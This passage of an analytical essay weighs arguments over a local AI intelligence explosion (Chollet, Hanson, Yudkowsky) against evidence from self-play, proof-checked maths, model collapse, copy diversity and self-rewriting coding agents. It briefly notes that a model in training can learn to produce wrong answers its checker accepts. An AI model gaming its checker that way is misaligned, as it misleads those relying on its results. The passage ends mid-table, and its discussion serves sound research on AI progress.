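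This may not be a reversal, because the essay denied only that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. A small program with a large knowledge base also fits the view that most ability lies outside the brain. It fits less well with his claim that an AI could no more build its successor than any of us could.

Chollet also continues to stress what present models cannot do. According to Fast Company Middle East, he created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to expose their difficulty with novel situations. Models have since improved quickly, at least on this test. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up.

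### Hanson on small insights

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in a 2008 blog exchange with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

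The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. The team dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

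Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too indirect. He thought the important factor was how quickly a system's output becomes part of the system that does the improving. A better mouse might help a programmer but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code changes the system that will write the next version.

They also disagreed about what a mind consists of. Hanson thinks most of the capability of minds and economies is "content", many separate innovations that accumulate over time, with occasional changes to the overall architecture. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is mostly architecture, the general ability to learn, which depends mostly on deep insights. If Hanson is right, even a brilliant new design would need to get an enormous amount of content from elsewhere, whereas on Yudkowsky's view a good design could get what it needs from a small group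 of programmers and then from a large store of electronic data.

Hanson once described Yudkowsky's AI as reinventing everything using only its architecture and raw data. Yudkowsky protested that the post containing this description did not represent his views "even poorly". The protest seems fair on this point, since his scenario includes teachers as well as data.

Yudkowsky supported his view by pointing to flaws in human thinking. He estimated that scientists spend so much time on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting this alone would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not mean you know how to make a car. I think Hanson has the stronger argument, because visible flaws show that improvements are possible but not how hard they are to find.

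They also pictured different amounts of growth. Hanson took the scenario to mean one AI would improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said the AI might take years to reach the critical point and would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology. His argument would still hold if that improvement took two years.

Hanson thinks growth could accelerate enormously. In a later recap of his position, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. After roughly a decade of transition, the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He rejects only a "local" explosion, in which a single AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then pull ahead after one big innovation in software architecture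 (his description is quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

Hanson's reason is partly that information leaks. He argues that early farmers and industrialists could not get as far ahead of their competitors as the first forms of life did, mainly because others could copy them. In an extreme case, the Cleveland ironmasters gave their results to rivals. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before. A feedback loop puts one developer ahead only if its rivals cannot use the same improvements, so this part of the dispute is about secrecy as much as intelligence.

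### Models as accumulated culture

Today's language models make the argument about civilisation more concrete, because developers train them on other people's writing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them to print, markets and bureaucracies. A language model summarises what many people have written, much as a market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, although none of them knows all of it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

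On this view, it makes little sense to ask how far a model could get without people. In a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell wrote that the perspective sidelines thinking about a technological "Singularity". *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper by Farrell and Shalizi, calls it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

But we cannot infer what a model can do next from where its knowledge came from. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not explore the world, revise its beliefs and choose new goals, since human brains do. In early 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from human capacities, but that was a judgement about the technology of the time and does not follow from the comparison with print.

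James Evans, one of the four authors, has since written much more boldly about AI agents. He and his colleagues expect an intelligence explosion, but a social one. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising many minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

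They also cite research on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The written reasoning resembles a conversation between people with different points of view who question and check one another. Developers had not trained the models to do this, but a model's reasoning becomes more conversational even when training rewards only accuracy. Evans and colleagues report that they deliberately strengthened the conversations and found them partly responsible for the models' accuracy on hard problems.

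They conclude that reasoning is social even inside one mind. But Yudkowsky could use the same finding to argue that if one model can hold a useful debate by itself, it already contains something that humans usually need several people for. The finding supports the value of different points of view, but not the claim that they must belong to different individuals.

### The argument in four premises

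These writers do not all make exactly the same argument, but most of what they share fits into four premises:

1. What people can achieve depends mostly on tools and knowledge that civilisation has accumulated.
2. No individual, however intelligent, could recreate that stock or get far beyond it alone.
3. An AI system would be in the same position as an individual, as one more participant.
4. One more participant changes the overall pace very little, because progress also depends on everyone else's work and on other bottlenecks.

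So AI improves at the level of civilisation, and no single system can run far ahead.

Chollet accepts all four premises. Hanson applies them to any single project, but thinks a large number of AI systems could make the whole economy grow much faster. Evans and colleagues likewise expect many participants rather than one. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues mainly support the first premise, which Yudkowsky has the least reason to reject, since a machine could get nearly everything it knows at the start from civilisation and still outpace civilisation afterwards.

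### Yudkowsky's replies

Chollet supports the first premise partly with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The MIRI reply points out that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, and that ours has many. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of another head as

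(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone using the rule needs no prior knowledge of the coin, and after a couple of hundred tosses predicts almost as well as someone who knew its bias from the start. Yudkowsky grants that a general learner needs some experience, but objects that Chollet moves from "some" to "a lot" without an argument. The objection is sound, but a coin has only one unknown quantity, and the example does not show how much experience a machine would need to improve a chip factory.

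**Inherited records.** Yudkowsky disputes the relevance of the second premise, that no individual could recreate the stock. He argues that a machine would not have to, because its developers can give it the records. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, started from a large collection of human games and did not need to learn by playing against masters. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use the collection and surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between Go and reasoning in general. He adds that "we didn't learn from aliens", so civilisation also taught itself.

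AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero support different conclusions. A system that starts with human records, as AlphaGo did, has already received the collective input, so at most it shows that a system could continue without receiving more. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, supports a more radical conclusion, but the rules of Go determine exactly who won, and a computer can quickly play millions of games against itself. By contrast, Thwaites had to smelt his ore to learn whether a method worked, and AI developers often have to train a model to learn whether a new training method is better. Civilisation advanced without an outside teacher, but that took billions of people and thousands of years.

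Yudkowsky has a good answer to the argument from children who grow up without human company. The visual cortex also fails to develop properly without light. Our ancestors always had both light and company, so evolution could rely on both. We therefore cannot tell from these children how much information culture supplies, or whether an engineer could supply it in some other way.

**Copying without re-education.** Chollet's point about longer training is a version of the burden of knowledge. Yudkowsky replies that the burden exists because every new human has to start learning from nothing, whereas a developer can copy a trained program along with everything it has learned. Educating a thousand physicists for 25 years each takes 25,000 years of education, but a thousand copies of a trained model need only one round of training, plus enough computers to run them. This is probably his best argument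 against the third premise, that an AI is just one more participant. But the copies all begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they may add less than a thousand physicists would.

**Bandwidth between parts.** People have to communicate through speech or writing, while the parts of one machine could exchange far more information directly. This is another reason for Yudkowsky to reject the third premise. Chollet had warned that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, and Yudkowsky objects that the same reasoning would imply humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Derex and Boyd's experiments, in which fully connected groups missed the best solutions, give a better reason for caution. Faster communication could make a system less inventive if it removes variety. But an engineer could restrict contact between the parts, so this is more a design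 problem than a fixed limit.

**Kasparov against the World.** The chess champion Garry Kasparov played and won a game against thousands of people, who coordinated through an online forum led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, so a machine would not need the processing power of a thousand brains to outthink a thousand people. This counts against the second premise, insofar as that premise implies that no individual can outdo a crowd. But Kasparov had studied other people's games for years, so he was also drawing on the shared stock of knowledge. Chess also suits a single mind unusually well, because thousands of people cannot each work out a separate part of one move. They can divide up the work of designing an airliner, and nobody would expect one person to outdo them at that.

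**Speed.** Chollet writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster and who have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might become only 50 times faster, partly because the researchers would have to run smaller experiments to avoid waiting for results. He also guesses that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

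To see what the first guess implies, suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster while everything else takes as long as before.

| Weeks spent on things other than thinking | New length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 weeks | 48 times |
| 10 | 10.1 weeks | 10 times |
| 20 | 20.1 weeks | 5 times |
| 50 | 50.1 weeks | 2 times |

A speed-up of about 50 requires faster thinking to shorten or avoid all but about 2% of the work. Yudkowsky gives no measurement to support a figure that low. His estimate does allow for losing 95% of the increase in speed, so he does not assume that intelligence makes every other input irrelevant. If he is right, a year would bring as much progress as 50 years do now, which would refute the fourth premise even if it were not called an explosion. If half the work has to wait for something other than thinking,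 that premise is much closer to the truth.

There is now some evidence that thinking and programming were at least partly a bottleneck. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. METR described the estimate as very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the work, withheld the most useful evidence from publication. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In this case it is not a single running model, because the estimate concerns a whole company with its staff and computers.

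Chollet infers from the modest achievements of very clever people that a very clever machine would also achieve little by itself. Yudkowsky replies that even Einstein had a brain of roughly the usual size and design, so we can learn little from his career about a mind with 100 times the capacity or a million times the speed. Even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but it would be wrong to infer from this that humans cannot.

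This weakens Chollet's case for the third premise, but the chimpanzee comparison also has a weakness, because humans who build rockets rely on a civilisation. A human who grew up alone in a forest would not build a rocket. Brains clearly matter too, since chimpanzees that grow up among people do not become engineers. The comparison suggests that a better brain can make far more use of a culture, but it doesn't suggest that such a brain can do without one.

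### Straight lines and runaway loops

Yudkowsky considers Chollet's claim of linear progress plainly false, since the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly accepts that recent science has not sped up, but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified system. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but argues that science has accelerated because it produces tools for doing more science. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which physicists now use for simulations.

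These trends do little to settle the argument. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for transistors and crop yields. The economy also grew while the population and the number of researchers were increasing, so its growth does not show that a system with fixed outside inputs could keep accelerating.

Yudkowsky is more convincing when he says that feedback loops differ in strength. A nuclear explosion and a savings account both involve positive feedback, but it would be unwise to judge the explosion by the savings account. The important question is therefore how strong the loop in AI research is. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. They said only that it was possible,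 though, and Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly 5–10 times stronger even to sustain itself.

### Where the two sides part

Neither side needs to claim that a machine would start from nothing, or that intelligence counts for nothing. Their remaining disagreement comes down to three questions:

1. Can a system add knowledge it was not given? Yudkowsky's extrapolation from Go requires that it can, including in fields without a cheap and exact test. If it can only rearrange what people already knew, its progress will stall when it has used up its inheritance.
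2. Do copies of one system count as contributors? If a thousand copies can do the work of a thousand different researchers, one developer could own something like a research community. If they mostly repeat one another's ideas and mistakes, the developer has one researcher who works very fast.
3. Do outside inputs remain necessary? The dispute is over how much of the work has to wait for new hardware, experiments or people, and whether a sufficiently capable system could find ways around the delays.

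## Whether a system can add knowledge it was not given

It is not obvious how a system could learn anything from its own output. A language model that writes a thousand pages and then trains on them has received nothing that it did not already contain. The situation changes if something outside the model sorts the good pages from the bad ones. A student who guesses the solution to an equation and substitutes it back in finds out whether the guess was right, even though nobody supplied the answer. AI developers use the same method to produce training data:

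1. The system proposes answers to a problem, usually many of them.
2. A checker tests each answer.
3. The system keeps the answers that pass.
4. It trains on them, which makes similar answers more likely, and starts again with harder problems.

Suppose a model solves one problem in ten. In a thousand attempts, it produces 100 correct solutions and 900 wrong ones. The model cannot reliably tell which are correct, so a checker supplies that information. The correct solutions are better than the model's average work, so training on only those can raise the average.

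### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes the best-known early case, AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing at random. Given a position, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. Before each move, the program used these estimates to search through possible continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The program then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game, and the improved network made the next search better. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

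People still supplied a good deal:

- the rules, and a simulator that applied them;
- the method of scoring a finished game;
- a network design suited to a grid, and the search procedure;
- the specialised chips that played and learned from the games.

AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how to play Go well and added that knowledge itself. But the rules of Go settle every fact about the game, so the program only had to work out their consequences. Mathematics is similar, because theorems follow from axioms. Biology is different, because nobody can work out what an enzyme does without at some point looking at organisms. Success at Go is therefore better evidence that a system can add knowledge in mathematics than in biology.

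### Code and formal proofs

A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, which gives each attempt something like a final score. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system that used Lean. Staff collected statements of varying difficulty without proofs, and the system trained on the proofs it found. After eight rounds it could prove 41.2% of a set of olympiad problems, up from a previous best of 29.3%. The system found the proofs itself, but people had chosen the problems it practised on.

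In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model also chooses its own problems. It writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then practises working out one of the three from the other two, for example which input would have produced a given output, and the computer checks its answers.

The model earns a reward for setting useful tasks. If it solves a task in a share s of its trial attempts, the reward is 1 − s, except that tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. A task it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The model therefore learns to set tasks that are just within its reach.

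The practice tasks were all about code, but this training raised the average mathematics score of one model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by 10.9 points, and that of a version specialised in coding by 15.2. The best system averaged 1.8 points higher across mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on problems that people had chosen.

The "zero" in the title applies only to this last stage of training. The models were versions of Qwen, whose developers had already trained them on a vast amount of human text and code. The gains depended on the starting model. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

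It is also unclear how much of the improvement was new ability. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared other models trained against a checker with the same models before that training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the earlier versions solved at least as many problems. This suggests the training mostly made models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach occasionally. Longer training might still add new ability, since AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and went far beyond them.

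### Training without a checker

Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can make them worse if nobody checks that output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of small language models, each on text written by its predecessor. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a passage about jackrabbits.

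A small example shows why rare content is lost first. Suppose one sentence in a collection of 100 mentions an obscure fact. If a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes 100 new sentences, the chance that none mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each later model learns only from the previous model's 100 sentences, it cannot recover a fact that is missing from them, and the chance that the fact has been lost reaches about 84% after ten rounds.

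Keeping the original 100 sentences in the training data prevents this loss. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) analyses a simple statistical model in which each round either replaces the earlier data or adds to it. After ten rounds of replacement, the error is ten times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate instead, the error after ten rounds is at most about 1.5 times the first-round error, and it never exceeds 1.65 times that error, however many rounds follow.

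A checker can both stop a model from getting worse and add something new, whereas old data can only stop it from getting worse. Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even imperfect checkers could prevent collapse on tasks such as summarising news. The less often the model is right, the more accurate the checker must be. The table shows what share of accepted answers is wrong if a checker accepts every right answer and a few wrong ones.

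| Share of the model's answers that are right | If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | If it accepts 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 50% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems may be useless for hard ones, where a system would have to go beyond what people already know. A model in training can also learn to produce the wrong answers that its checker accepts. Zhao and colleagues checked answers by running code, partly because a neural network trained to grade answers is easier to fool.

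Lean is a nearly perfect checker of mathematical proofs. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, says that Lean surely contains bugs but expects it to accept a false proof extremely rarely. This makes mathematics a good place to look for knowledge that a system found before any person did.

### Erdős's problems

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually found solutions that were already published, which was useful but added no new ones. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

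Bloom later helped design a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Each AI model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed.

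Erdős first posed one of the five problems in 1931. Every selection of numbers from the set {1, 2, 4, 8} has a different total. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. With powers of two, the fraction is a half, and mathematicians had found sets that lower it to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers, the fraction can be as small as one likes.

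Astra started with the questions, decades of partial results and Lean's library of formal mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave it an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, although in an earlier test such a copy had made no difference to models' scores. The complete solutions were new, since in August nobody knew of a complete solution to any of the conjectures. It is harder to judge how new the ideas were, because a solution to an open problem often rearranges known techniques.

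Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962, is a good example of adding knowledge by combining old ideas. The proof, which Bloom and Adamczewski call surprisingly short, works by counting certain orderings of the points in a network in two ways. If it needs no recent mathematics, the ingredients had been available for decades, and many able people had missed the combination. Historians describe many steps of this kind in cumulative invention, so a new combination of old ideas should count as added knowledge for a machine as it does for a person.

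Lean checked the proofs, and Bloom reviewed the formal statements that had not come from an existing library. Mathematicians had not yet fully understood the solutions when the paper appeared. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed on.

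The results have been verified to varying degrees. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%, citing the repository. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, so the share may have risen since. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two papers that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

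It is also hard to tell how much help the model had. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement is the problem mathematicians were asking about. Two of OpenAI's most publicised results show how this can go wrong.

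In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Its agents took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. But Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A proof checker cannot settle whether the system was given their work.

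In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. The physicists reviewing the work later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves only a weaker kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly rules out. If so, the computer correctly checked a result that does not solve the relevant part of the problem.

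These disputes affect a few prominent claims but cast little doubt on the Erdős results, where people had finalized the formal statements before any model attempted them. Those results alone show that a system can add mathematical knowledge nobody gave it, although it fails most of the time.

### The enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) makes a similar claim for biology. CRISPR, now the basis of much gene editing, was first noticed as an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours picking out 3,500 candidates. The company narrowed these to 20, and one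 agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first found them in 2022. His group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later used. Mestre had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those conversations.

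If Anthropic is right, this looks like a multiple discovery. Claude and Mestre's group had the same data and each found the pattern. The result would then be new to Claude but not to everyone. If Mestre's drafts did reach the model through training, Claude may have added very little. Leibniz's case raised the same difficulty, since he had access to some of Newton's work but probably did not take his method from it. Historians could examine Leibniz's notes to see what he had read and when. Somebody independent would need to examine Anthropic's training records to settle Claude's case.

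Claude worked from DNA sequences and experimental data that other people had collected. Its contribution was to pick out a pattern worth investigating, which Anthropic says can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. No peer-reviewed journal has published the work, and nobody knows what the enzymes do. A computer can confirm that a DNA sequence repeats, but researchers need experiments to find out what it is for. The biologist Aaron Engelhart called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing.

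### Where a test is slow or missing

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, so a computer has no single number or shape to check. Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that this applies to a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of the same project, 30 referees assessed 39 AI submissions, with two or three assigned to each. That makes about a hundred reports, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of millions of games.

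Formal proof lets a computer check many more kinds of problem, but the proofs can be very long. A human reader could follow OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem because it cited a deep theorem that experts already accepted. Lean's library did not include that theorem, so the formal version had to prove it from scratch and ran to 1.2 million lines. AI systems now do much of the translation into formal proof themselves, as in the Navier–Stokes case, so a system can sometimes help build the test it needs. To test an enzyme, it would still need a laboratory and time for experiments.

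It is even harder to test whether a system can decide which questions deserve an answer. Absolute Zero rewards a task for being difficult but solvable, so a pointless puzzle earns as much as an important one of the same difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures only how well a system solves problems, although finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspect the model itself posed some of the questions in OpenAI's release, because those questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's query about this.

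## Whether many copies of one model count as many contributors

A developer with a model that can find new results can run many copies of it at once. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, ten billion copies could run for every one running today, more than the number of people alive. How many researchers those copies would equal depends on how much their work differs.

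### Why attempts have to differ

Suppose an attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the 100 attempts are identical, they all succeed or all fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is still 1%. The average number of successes is one whether the attempts are identical or independent, but when identical attempts succeed, 99 of the 100 solutions are repeats. Most real cases lie in between. If 50 attempts repeat one idea and the other 50 all differ, there are 51 distinct attempts and the chance of at least one success is 40%. In Charles Jones's equation, λ accounts for this kind of duplication. It would be 1 if every copy did something different and 0 if they all did the same thing.

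Copies of a language model rarely give identical answers, because the model chooses each word partly at random. If a model is estimated to have a 1% chance of solving a problem, this randomness may or may not make extra copies useful. They will help a lot if the estimate means that the model finds the solution once in every 100 tries. But if it means there is a 1% chance that the model can solve the problem at all, a thousand copies are no better than one. Developers often can't tell which is true until they have paid for the attempts.

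Two models that often choose the same wrong answer probably share a weakness, whereas two that both answer correctly may have reasoned quite differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer and compares that with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question, since some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone.

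### How alike the answers are

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots, answering each request 50 times. Another model converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that the similarity of two answers could be scored. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

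For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, built by different companies, averaged 0.81. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. These results suggest that a developer would gain less variety than expected by adding a competitor's model to its own.

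However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they get high similarity scores even if their ideas differ. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but the raw scores exaggerate it. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so we do not know whether 50 people would have given more varied answers.

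Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river. The answers included 37 different comparisons, among them a sculptor and a pickpocket, but 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

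For invention, rare answers may matter more than how similar the answers are on average. If a model takes some unusual approach once in 200 tries, 1,000 copies have a 99% chance of taking it at least once. A thousand copies that usually give the same answer could therefore still explore many approaches usefully, provided that something can pick out the unusual answer that works. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but in a field without an easy test, the useful answer could easily go unnoticed among hundreds of similar ones.

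Developers can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, although Jiang and colleagues had found little benefit from a method that picks less likely words more often. Developers could also assign each copy a different approach or tell it what the others have already tried. None of these studies measured research ideas, where copies might agree because one approach is the most promising.

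### Copies that inherit from one another

People with the same schooling become different contributors partly because they go on to do different work. Copies of a model can diverge similarly if each keeps the results of its own work and passes them on. In an early experiment, *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of simple agents by trial and error. New agents could learn from earlier ones but also had to explore for themselves. They outperformed agents that learned over a single lifetime with the same total experience.

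Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied inheritance to agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and tests the result. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. It then repeats four steps:

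1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, producing a child.
4. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score, the share of tasks it solves, and on how many working children it already has. The chance is proportional to

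1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + children)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose the weaker agent. Favoring agents with fewer children keeps several lines of development going.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system missing.

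| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
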